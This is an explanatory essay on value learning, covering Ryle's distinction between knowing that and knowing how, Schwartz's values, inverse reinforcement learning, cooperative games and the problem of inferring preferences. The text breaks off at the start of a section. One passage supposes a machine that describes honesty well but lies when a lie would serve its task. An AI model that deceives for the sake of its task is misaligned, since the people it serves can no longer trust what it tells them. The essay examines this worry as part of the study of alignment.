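# Whether machines can learn human values

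## What counts as a human value, and what it is to learn one

Human values are the things people care about and treat as reasons for acting, judging or feeling, such as honesty, family, safety, freedom and God. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "value learning" to mean having a machine learn these values from data instead of rules written by programmers. They hope that a capable machine that has learned what people value will act in ways people can live with. Whether that hope makes sense depends on what a value is, and on whether a child or a machine can learn a value the way they learn a fact or a skill.

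Learning honesty can mean several things for a seven-year-old girl. She may know that people frown on lying because her parents have told her so. She may have the skill to give an answer that is true and hurts nobody, such as saying she loves the blue when her grandmother gives her a scratchy jumper and asks whether she likes it. She may tell the truth most of the time out of habit. Or honesty may matter to her, so that she feels bad after a lie that nobody noticed and owns up to breaking a cup when she could have blamed the cat.

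A person can easily have some of these without the others. A child can recite the rule and still lie often. A confidence trickster has plenty of tact and knows better than most people how much his victims value honesty, since his trade depends on it. Someone in the habit of telling the truth may abandon it the first time a lie would bring a real benefit. And a child who cares a great deal about honesty can still be very tactless about an unwanted jumper.

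### Knowing that, knowing how, and caring

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. His example is a boy learning chess. The boy knows how to play if he makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats, even if he cannot state a single rule. Being able to recite the rules is not enough. The boy might have learned the game just by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they accepted. Ryle thought tact was similar, since people exercise it intelligently although nobody has written down its rules.

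Ryle argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that an intelligent act always has two parts, first consulting a proposition about what to do and then carrying it out. He argued that this view leads to a regress, because consulting a proposition is itself something a person can do well or stupidly. Faced with the jumper, the girl would have to pick the right maxim out of all those she has heard (tell the truth, don't hurt people, say thank you) and fit it to this grandmother on this afternoon. If picking well meant consulting a further maxim about picking, she would need another maxim to pick that one, and so on without end, so she could never answer. There must therefore be a competence that does not consist in consulting rules.

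Ryle's view was dominant for a long time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes it as the received view. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in 2001, arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls their account highly contested. Stanley later added that Ryle had refuted a view nobody holds, namely that people recite propositions to themselves before every clever act. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, replies that philosophers whose books Ryle owned had expressed something very like that view in print.

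The outcome of this dispute matters less for values than one might expect. Suppose Stanley and Williamson are right, and the girl's tact consists in knowing that a certain way of answering is both truthful and kind. She could know that and still not care whether she is truthful.

On Ryle's account, people build habits by drill, until each performance is a copy of the one before, and skills by training, in which each performance changes the next. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill, but nobody learns to read a map that way. A girl whose parents had only drilled her to say "it was me" might say it when she hadn't done it.

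None of this yet covers the girl who minds about honesty, but Ryle had considered cases like hers before he wrote about chess. Dougherty (2020), in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, traces the distinction to a 1940 paper in which Ryle asked what shows that someone has a moral principle. A person with "academic" knowledge of the principle states it readily and at the right moments, and says other things that presuppose it. A person with "operative" knowledge readily acts on it, and after a lapse feels guilty and resolves to do better. Ryle placed the person who is eager to win others over to the principle and to talk them out of breaking it somewhere between the two. He started from a puzzle about conscience. I can be convinced that you ought not to have lied, but I cannot have a pang of conscience on your behalf. Ryle answered that a conviction may be academic or operative,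 while conscience expresses only operative knowledge.

Most of the argument about machines depends on a similar distinction, between learning about a value and acquiring it. To *learn about* a value is to form true beliefs about what someone values, while to *acquire* a value is to come to care about the thing oneself, so that it guides one's own choices. An anthropologist can learn in detail what a village holds sacred without changing her own values, and a toddler cares about her mother long before she has any beliefs about what people value. Learning about a value is not quite the same as Ryle's academic knowledge, which concerns a principle rather than a person or group. The girl can find out that her grandmother prizes honesty without having any opinion on whether lying is wrong.

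### What researchers have meant by "human values"

Economists usually mean preferences. A preference ranks one option above another, and people show it in their choices or state it when asked. Preferences are convenient to study because an observer can record choices. But a ranking leaves out the reason for it. If the girl owns up about the cup, she prefers confessing to blaming the cat, even if her only reason is that she expects a worse punishment for lying. Rewording a choice can also reverse a person's ranking.

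Others mean desires. Desires move people, but people also have desires they would rather not have, such as a smoker's craving for cigarettes, and the girl may badly want to blame the cat even though honesty matters to her. Philosophers often mean moral judgements, such as the judgement that lying is wrong. Those leave out much of what people care about, such as music, a football club or grandchildren, and a person can sincerely make such a judgement without acting on it. Psychologists who study values mostly mean priorities in life, or what matters to a person across many situations and how much it matters compared with other things.

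The best-known account of this last sort comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural research, found his theory in 34 articles, more than any other model of values; filial piety came next with 13. In the 1970s the psychologist Milton Rokeach had asked people to rank 18 end-states of life and, separately, 18 ways of behaving. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky used that survey as their starting point.

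In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. He considers them beliefs bound up with feeling. He derives ten basic values from three kinds of need that he takes all human beings to share: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive and do well.

| Value | What a person who holds it is after | Group |
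|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
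| Conformity | Holding back what would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The order matters because Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with the last, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. A person can pursue neighbouring values in the same action. Achievement is next to power, for example, because seeking success tends to help someone who is also seeking authority. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when someone pursuing their own success often has less time to help a friend in need. The circle is a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they like, and a later version of the theory divides it into 19 values.

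The arrangement can be tested. If an attitude is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the others should weaken step by step in both directions round the circle. Schwartz illustrates the approach with more than 35,000 people who answered the European Social Survey in 2002–3. People who gave high priority to universalism and hedonism were more likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, while those who gave high priority to conformity and tradition were less likely to agree.

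Honesty is not among Schwartz's ten values because he distinguishes values by motive, and people can be honest for different motives. Schwartz notes that benevolence and conformity both lead people to cooperate, but people acting from benevolence do so because they want to, while people acting from conformity do so to avoid trouble for themselves. For Schwartz, a girl who confesses for her grandmother's sake is acting on a different value from one who confesses for fear of a scolding, even though both confess.

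*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four questionnaires that Schwartz developed to find out which values people hold. The oldest lists 57 abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth", and people rate each from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The others describe a person in a sentence or two and ask how much that person is like the respondent. One portrait for conformity reads: "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." In the short version used by the European Social Survey (items published by GESIS, a German social science institute), the portrait for power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The abstract list works only if people have put their values into words for themselves, while the portraits require only that people recognise themselves in a description, much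 as Ryle's chess player can spot a wrong move without being able to state the rule.

Answers to the abstract list separated all ten values in only 30% of 49 samples. Answers to the newest portrait questionnaire separated all ten in 80% of 90 samples, and all 19 narrower values in 65%. The usual failure is a mild one in which two neighbouring values merge, roughly as one should expect of a continuum. Schwartz reports evidence for the circle from 67 nations. When researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the survey had missed, the new items fell under the existing ten values. However, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes earlier attempts at validation in China as inconsistent. The circle looks like a sound map of what people say matters to them. It is less informative about how honesty came to matter to anyone, and a reader can learn about a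 respondent's values from a completed questionnaire without adopting any of them.

Schwartz describes two ways that people's value priorities shift, neither of which looks much like learning a fact. People mostly come to care more about values they can readily act on and less about those their circumstances keep them from acting on. For example, people whose jobs leave them free to make decisions come to care more about self-direction. Power and security, however, matter more to people when they face hardship.

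### A taboo is not a taste

Schwartz's questionnaires treat every value as a goal of greater or lesser importance. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that a machine would need to know more than how important each value is. He criticizes expected utility theory, which economists and many AI researchers use to describe choice. In this theory, each outcome has a number for how much a person wants it, and the person picks the action with the highest number on average. A shopper's liking for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's refusal to eat pork both become numbers, one larger than the other. But people treat the two differently. A small discount will get the shopper to switch flavours, whereas offering the believer money to eat pork is an insult, and offering more may make it worse.

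Willingness to trade is one of several differences Miller lists. People seldom pretend about whether they like an aisle seat, but they do pretend about politics and religion. Some disgust at foods may be fixed by the age of ten, while tastes in cooking go on changing into middle age. If you know that a man is an Orthodox Jew, you can infer a lot about his diet but very little about which films he likes. So a machine's success at guessing people's taste in films is almost no evidence of how it would handle their religion.

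A researcher who works on value learning objected that a utility function can represent any difference that shows up in behaviour, including a taboo on pork, if it gives pork a low enough number in every circumstance. Miller conceded that a "taboo" label would be useless unless it changed what the machine inferred or did. The objection seems right about what a utility function can represent, but the point about learning still holds, because someone who understands that a refusal is a taboo can predict from one instance what would otherwise take a great many. Honesty can be either a taboo or a value weighed against others, since one child may refuse to lie whatever she is offered while another weighs truth against kindness each time and sometimes chooses kindness.

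Miller writes about how a machine could learn about values, but a machine might classify every human value correctly without caring about any of them.

### Four questions about learning

Four questions help clarify what someone means by saying that a person or a machine has learned a value. Can someone pass it on by telling? Does learning it take practice? Can the learner forget it? Does it motivate the learner?

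Telling is enough to teach facts. The girl's parents can teach her in one sentence that people frown on lying. But telling is not enough to teach tact, and Ryle thought this explained Socrates' old puzzle about why good people cannot simply pass on their goodness. In a 1945 lecture that Dougherty discusses, Ryle said, "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." It is less clear whether telling people something can ever make them care. People do sometimes come to care because of something they heard or read, as when a plain description of a slaughterhouse turns a reader vegetarian, but the description may only have brought out a concern for animals that was already there.

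Practice divides the cases in much the same place. The fact needs none, the habit needs repetition, and the skill needs repetition with correction.

We talk about losing a value differently from losing a fact or a skill. Ryle observed that we forget how to tie a reef-knot just as we forget the German word for "knife". But we don't ordinarily say that someone has forgotten to value honesty. We say that she has stopped caring about it or has changed. Ryle later argued that nobody can simply forget the difference between right and wrong, because knowing it includes caring about it.

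The question about motivation matters most for machines. Neither the fact nor the skill gives the girl any reason to be truthful, and she could use her tact just as well for lying. A habit keeps her truthful as long as she isn't strongly tempted to lie. If she cares about being truthful, she is already motivated, since motivation is part of caring. So an engineer who shows that a machine can describe honesty perfectly, or even tell the truth gracefully, has not yet shown that anything in the machine would keep it truthful when a lie would serve its task better.

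### The terms for machines, and four views

Much of machine learning uses *reward*, a signal of how good or bad an experience or output was, which the learner uses to adjust. A *value function* is the learner's estimate of the total reward it can expect from a given state or action. "Value" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the learner cares about anything. Suppose that confessing about the cup gets the girl a scolding, worth −1, and then a few weeks of extra trust, worth +3 in total. Confessing has an immediate reward of −1 but a value of +2, if she estimates it correctly and counts later rewards in full.

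Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. That text contains far more sentences about lying than any person will read in a lifetime. *Fine-tuning* is later training on examples or documents the developers choose. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which people or another model score the answers and the scores serve as reward. Some write a *constitution*, which describes the character and values they want the model to have, and use it in training.

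People who study whether such training could teach a machine human values disagree about what a value is. Some think values are preferences, which a machine can infer by watching what people do. Others think values develop from reward and experience in animals, people and perhaps artificial learners. Some philosophers think values are reasons, which a learner with enough understanding can recognize for itself. Still others think that having a value means caring in a way that only a certain kind of upbringing produces, and they doubt that a machine has anything that such an upbringing could shape.

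## The view that values are preferences to be inferred from behaviour

Many AI researchers treat a person's values as facts about her that nobody can observe directly, but that her behaviour gives evidence of. If she walks past three cafés every morning to get to a fourth, she probably likes something about the fourth. On this view, a machine could learn what people value the way it learns anything else, by gathering evidence and looking for the explanation that fits it best.

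The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of this view. He wants machines to learn human preferences from human behaviour and satisfy them as fully as they can, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues recount in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). He also wants a machine to start out uncertain about those preferences, so that it has a reason to learn them. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), defining values as preferences is the dominant approach in both the theory and the practice of alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with human values.

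On this view a machine has to learn about people's values, but it need not acquire them.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring the reward from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell set out the task in 2000. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes their definition, which is to determine "the reward function being optimized" from measurements of someone's behaviour over time.

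Suppose a woman walks to work, and programmers give a machine a record of her route and a map showing where each turning leads. The machine tests candidate reward functions, which score routes on things like walking time, noise and trees. For each candidate, it calculates the highest possible score and keeps the candidate if her route achieves it. If she goes through the park although the main road is five minutes quicker, and each minute lowers the score by 1, then the park must add at least 5. The machine can now suggest a walk in a city she has never visited, which it couldn't do if it had only copied her left and right turns.

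Many reward functions are consistent with the woman's route. The park could be worth 5 or 500. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes all routes equally good, including hers. Ng and Russell dealt with this problem by picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee finding the woman's own reward function.

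Later researchers also gave up the assumption that people always choose what is best for them. In the model that most of them now use, people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If coffee is worth 2 to someone and tea is worth 1, she picks coffee about 73% of the time. If coffee is worth 4 instead, she picks it about 95% of the time. Researchers can therefore infer that she prefers coffee even if she sometimes picks tea, and how often she picks coffee is evidence of how much she prefers it.

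### A machine that does not know what its user wants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, pointed out that a robot should not infer its owner's reward function from her behaviour and adopt it as its own. People's behaviour in the morning shows a desire for coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The robot should aim for its owner to have coffee. So even the people who did most to develop this approach wanted a machine to learn about human values without acquiring them.

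They also objected that acting efficiently is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes herself a quick coffee while the robot watches never shows it where she keeps the spare supply or what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate, and the robot never gets to ask what a button does.

Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human knows her reward function, and the robot knows only how likely each possible reward function is. In each round, both act and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function, and the robot updates its beliefs before the next round. Because they share the reward, both gain if the human teaches and the robot learns, though the rules require neither.

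Their office-supplies example shows how this changes behaviour. The human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, against 1 for one of each. But a robot that treats this as an ordinary expert demonstration will infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, settle on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever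 θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The researchers found the same thing when they simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert went straight to the most rewarding spot on a grid and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account also visited the other good spots, and the robot did better afterwards. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way of solving such games that also didn't require assuming the human is rational. In its simulations, too, the humans acted in ways that taught the robots, and the robots interpreted those actions as teaching.

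McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They suggest that the field's habit of treating alignment as coordinating objective functions probably comes from the cooperative game.

The game's designers wrote the robot's aim into the rules, so it tries to maximise the human's reward from the first move and has to learn only what that means for this particular person. This works as long as somebody can write such an aim into a machine. Developers of language models mostly cannot. They train a system on text and on people's ratings of its answers, and its aims, if it has any, are whatever that training produces.

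### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Recent work has tried the method on traits that look more like values than a preference for coffee or staples does. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine could learn a group's level of altruism by watching its members play a video game. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study (2025), Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, compared this to how children learn values, which he thinks are more "caught" than "taught".

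The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which a cook puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup and delivers it, as many times as possible in 60 seconds. A second cook worked in the kitchen next door and had to walk much further for onions. Players did not know that this cook was a computer program, which asked for help whenever it passed the counter between the kitchens empty-handed. Players could help by leaving an onion on the counter, but doing so used up some of their own time.

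In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. The researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 episodes, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it down, and 476 of these ended with a gift. They gave the machine 18 numbers for each moment of play, recording details such as where the cook stood and whether the other cook had an onion.

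For each group, the machine started with an arbitrary reward function. It then repeatedly trained an artificial player on that function, compared where the player went with where the people had gone, and adjusted the function to reduce the difference. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot counts as 1, the learned reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

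The team then tested these rewards in new settings. In all six new kitchen layouts, with no further training, the agent with the Latino group's rewards leaned more towards sharing. In a quite different task, an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one at each of 100 steps, and the agent with the Latino group's rewards again gave more often.

The kitchen result is decent evidence that an inferred reward carries over to new situations of the same kind. The donation result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" should become "the other agent has the resource", and they reused the values 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that gets more reward when somebody else has money will tend to give more away. Nobody has yet checked whether Latino and White people differ in the donation task, though Oliveira and colleagues recommend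 this test.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the groups is due to culture. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers mention gender and politics as other influences on how people played. Individuals within each group differed far more than the two group averages did. Players whom the program helped in the second round also shared noticeably more in the third, so a minute of help was enough to change the behaviour the machine was supposed to learn from.

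The numbers also can't show why a player gave an onion away. One player might have felt for the other cook (benevolence, in Schwartz's terms), while another found it awkward to ignore a request (conformity). Both would have raised the same number, but the two players might behave very differently when nobody was asking.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to distinguish separate values. Their method takes a list of value labels from its designers, then uses demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action to learn how well each action serves each value and how much weight a given person puts on each value. Two drivers could agree on which road is safer and which is faster but take different roads because they weigh safety and speed differently. The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated route choices in a network modelled on Shanghai's. Route choice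 proved difficult because values that tend to go together are hard to tell apart in what people do. Since the demonstrators were simulated, the tests show that the method can recover weights from agents who choose by adding up weighted values, but not whether people choose that way.

### One behaviour, many possible values

All these methods assume something about how people's preferences lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such an assumption, behaviour alone places no limit on what a person's reward function might be (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017; presented at NeurIPS 2018).

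A person can be modelled as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, specifies how good or bad each action is in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's behaviour, p(R) = π, and an observer sees only π. Inferring R from π is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to work out the first, which could be 3 or −3 because the product alone doesn't determine it.

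Consider a man who takes cake whenever there is cake. At least three descriptions fit him perfectly.

| Description of the man | Reward for taking cake | Reward for leaving it | How he chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Bring cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Keep cake away from him |
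| Indifferent creature of routine | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |

More observation can settle some doubts. If the cake is always on the left of the tray, he may just like the left, and a waiter can test this by turning the tray round. Doubt about the scale of his rewards is harmless, because doubling them all would leave his choices unchanged. But a man who loves cake, one who hates it and one who follows a routine would all take cake in every situation anyone could arrange, so no experiment on his choices can show which he is. A machine that picks the wrong description could do him a lot of harm by trying to help.

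Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this does not work here. They measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward has to contain enough information to generate the man's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. All three descriptions in the table come very close to that minimum. The program for the cake lover needs only the behaviour plus two short instructions: give a reward of 1 to whatever he does, and choose the action with the highest reward. The program for the hater adds two minus signs, and the program for the creature of routine needs no rewards.

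The same trick with minus signs works on any description. Suppose we had a full and sensible account of a real woman, including her actual values and weaknesses. A second account that reversed every value and the way she plans would predict exactly the same behaviour and be almost exactly as simple.

The sensible account is probably also longer than the silly ones, because it has to include how irrational the person is and in which situations. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A proper account of a person would have to include details like this, and a preference for simplicity counts against each one.

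Armstrong and Mindermann label that last step a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language to make the right answer very short. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who introduced Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, adds that the proof concerns one particular measure of simplicity. He finds it suggestive, but it does not clearly extend to the methods engineers use to keep their models simple.

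Knowing how an agent works internally does not always settle what it values. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and from then on presses another. Even though we know its whole program, we can say that the switch was like coercive brain surgery that stopped the agent from doing what it wanted, that it released the agent from a tiresome obligation, or that it changed what the agent enjoyed. The example works partly because the agent is so simple that its program contains nothing to help us choose between these descriptions. A human brain has much more structure, including circuits that respond to reward, and the theorem does not cover such evidence because it deals only with behaviour. Someone would still have to decide which of those circuits count as the person's values.

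### What a learner has to assume

People work out each other's values all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what human beings tend to want and what counts as a sensible choice. They call these normative assumptions. A machine would need some too, and most replies to Armstrong and Mindermann's result are proposals about which ones to give it.

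Researchers usually assume that people are rational apart from some random noise. This rules out the perfectly irrational cake hater, but it also makes the machine mistake systematic errors for preferences. A person who keeps putting off a visit to the dentist, for example, will seem to prefer toothache. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the common models of how preferences lead to behaviour are all much simpler than the real relationship, so conclusions drawn from them could be unsound. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, contrasts the rational model with one in which a fast, automatic system and a slower one interact to produce choices. If the man took the cake because of the fast system, his choice may be poor evidence of what he would want on reflection.

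A more ambitious reply is to let the machine learn people's biases along with their values. Some researchers have built in particular weaknesses, such as planning only a step or two ahead or giving too much weight to the present, and had the machine estimate these together with the person's preferences. If someone orders salad for next week's lunch and cake for today's, a machine programmed to allow for short-sightedness can infer that he wants to eat better but keeps giving in. But a programmer has to supply that possibility. Without it, the machine could just as well infer that he likes cake today and salad next week. Other researchers have the machine learn how people plan, starting from something close to noisy rationality, but what it learns then depends on that starting point.

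One could also ask people what they value. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, discusses the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. On that assumption, the man's groans after every slice are evidence that he hates cake, or at least that he has a weakness for it that he would rather not have. The drawback is that people sometimes lie or leave things out.

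Bayesian theory of mind is the most developed of the replies. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. In the Bayesian version, the machine considers combinations of wants and beliefs, rather than wants alone, and estimates the probability of each from how likely it was beforehand and how well it explains what the person did. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

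Suppose the machine has heard Ben complain about anchovies and puts the chance that he likes them at 5%. Suppose also that he would take a can of them 90% of the time if he likes them, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if he doesn't. Seeing him take the can raises the machine's estimate to about 32%, so a mistake is still the more likely explanation. If he takes the same kind of can again the next week, the estimate rises to 81%.

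This is much closer to how a friend would reason about Ben than a bare search for a reward function. But it does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The 5% had to be supplied from outside the calculation, which also assumes that people mostly pick the can they believe will give them what they want, and so leaves out the possibility that Ben reliably picks what he hates.

Like nearly everyone, I find it hard to worry much about that Ben, and this agreement is itself one of the shared assumptions. The difficult cases are those where two ordinary descriptions fit the same behaviour. A man who eats cake at his desk every afternoon may enjoy it, or he may have a habit he would be glad to lose, and his colleagues could know him for years without being sure which. So a machine can learn facts about people's values from their behaviour, but only if somebody first gives it a fairly good idea of what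 people are like.

### Values that nobody has had a chance to show

De Font-Reaulx thinks a further difficulty would remain even if a machine could read every action correctly. He strongly prefers not to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had one there, so no record of his behaviour shows this value. People care about countless things that have never come up in their lives, including inventions that don't exist yet and disasters that have never happened. Predicting these values from the few a person has shown is what he calls the value generalization problem.

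Statistics can solve some of this problem. A music service can guess which unfamiliar bands a listener will like because millions of other people have listened to them. That won't work for a choice that depends on the details of one person's life, or for an event without precedent. The problem also grows with the machine's power. A machine that could change the climate would need information about what people think of a great many possible climates, which is far more than a program needs about its user's taste in songs to pick the next one.

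De Font-Reaulx's solution starts from the fact that people manage this easily. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as staying healthy. He argues that most human values are connected, because people value many things for the sake of other things they value, whereas many researchers assume that human values are a long and messy list.

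His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. An observer can infer from this that she values being vaccinated, and from that, that she values not having the flu. Someone who knows that she dreads the flu and trusts vaccines can also predict, before she acts, that she will want the shot.

He offers a formula for this:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here V(o) is the total worth of an outcome o to a person, and r(o) is what o is worth to her in itself. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes by changing the chances of x, as she sees them:

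Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x if o) + V(not x) · P(not x if o)] − [V(x) · P(x if not o) + V(not x) · P(not x if not o)]

For example, having the flu might be worth −100 to Miriam and not having it 0. She thinks her risk of catching it this winter is 0.4 without the vaccine and 0.1 with it. The shot will give her a sore arm, worth −5.

- With the vaccine, she expects −100 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = −10.
- Without it, she expects −100 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = −40.
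- The impact of vaccination on flu is −10 − (−40) = 30.
- The vaccination is worth −5 + 30 = 25.

By the same formula, she would stay at home if she learned that she was already immune, because the impact would drop to 0 and the vaccination would be worth −5. Given how bad she considers flu and a sore arm, the shot is worth having only if it cuts her risk by more than five percentage points.

The probabilities have to describe what vaccination causes. People who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more, and a machine that only compared them with unvaccinated people would attribute the effects of handwashing to the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx therefore has the machine take Miriam's picture of the world and change only whether she gets vaccinated.

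The formula explains values that serve other values and takes the rest as given. A machine can use it to work out why Miriam wants a vaccine, but the −100 for flu has to come from her behaviour, from what she says or from assumptions about people in general. The cousin and the scorpion make an easy case because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy. A believer's refusal to eat pork is harder. If he refuses because God forbids it and not because of its consequences, the refusal is entirely part of r(o), and knowing his other values may not help a machine predict it.

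### Preferences without the reasons behind them

De Font-Reaulx also argues that inverse reinforcement learning does not find the reward it is meant to infer. In the psychology he relies on, people have a basic capacity to find experiences good or bad, which corresponds to reward. They use this and their beliefs about what leads to what to work out an outcome's overall worth, which corresponds to a value function. Their choices reflect this overall worth. A machine that infers a "reward" from Miriam's choice is therefore likely to recover the 25, which is a preference, and to miss both the −5 and the −100 that produced it.

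Such a machine would conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. It might offer her the shot again after she had become immune. It would have no reason to expect that she would also want to avoid a coughing colleague, since it has never connected the vaccine with the flu. An economist's utility function also leaves out her reason for getting vaccinated.

In the cooking study, for example, the 18 numbers recorded whether there were onions in the pot but not whether anyone had delivered a soup, and the machine inferred that both groups put a high value on onions in the pot. Presumably the players cared about onions only as a way to deliver soup. If the rules had changed so that customers wanted tomato soup, the players would have stopped using onions, while the agent would have kept adding them to the pot.

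However, the charge goes a little too far as a criticism of the method in general. The walker's machine had a map of where each turning led, and a machine with a comparable model of illness that included flu could explain Miriam's shot by a large penalty for catching flu months later. It would also need to see enough of her other choices to tell the two explanations apart. De Font-Reaulx himself suggests building such models of the world into inverse reinforcement learning. His objection applies most directly to systems whose designers have left out the things that people's choices are ultimately about, which designers can do without noticing.

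A machine that represents a person's beliefs and values separately has to choose between what he wants given his beliefs and what he would want if he knew the facts, a choice it could otherwise ignore. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. Suppose the pleasure is worth 10 to him and serious illness −100. If he thinks smoking adds one percentage point to his risk of illness, then smoking is worth 9 to him. If it really adds 20 points, it would be worth −10 to him if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help him to smoke. Watching him for longer would not settle this, because a machine that had both numbers exactly would still need to be told which one to act on.

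## The view that values grow out of reward and experience

Someone who infers the smoker's preferences from his behaviour can take his enjoyment of cigarettes and fear of illness as given. Other researchers want to explain how he came to have them. They think people are born with hardly any values and develop them through reward and experience, rather than discovering them in the world. A newborn has a brain that learns and a few innate reward signals, such as pleasure at a sweet taste and distress at pain. Over many years, these signals shape the brain until the child cares about honesty, her grandmother or a football club.

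This view concerns how people acquire values, not how an observer finds out what those values are. Its proponents disagree about what a value is once it has formed, and about how much evolution contributed before any learning took place.

### What a preference leaves out

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that AI researchers wanted machines to learn human values but had no satisfactory definition of them. The closest concept they had was a preference, which is in effect a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and returns the person's choice. Economists can use this function without knowing how the person arrives at the choice, but Sotala thought a machine would need to know.

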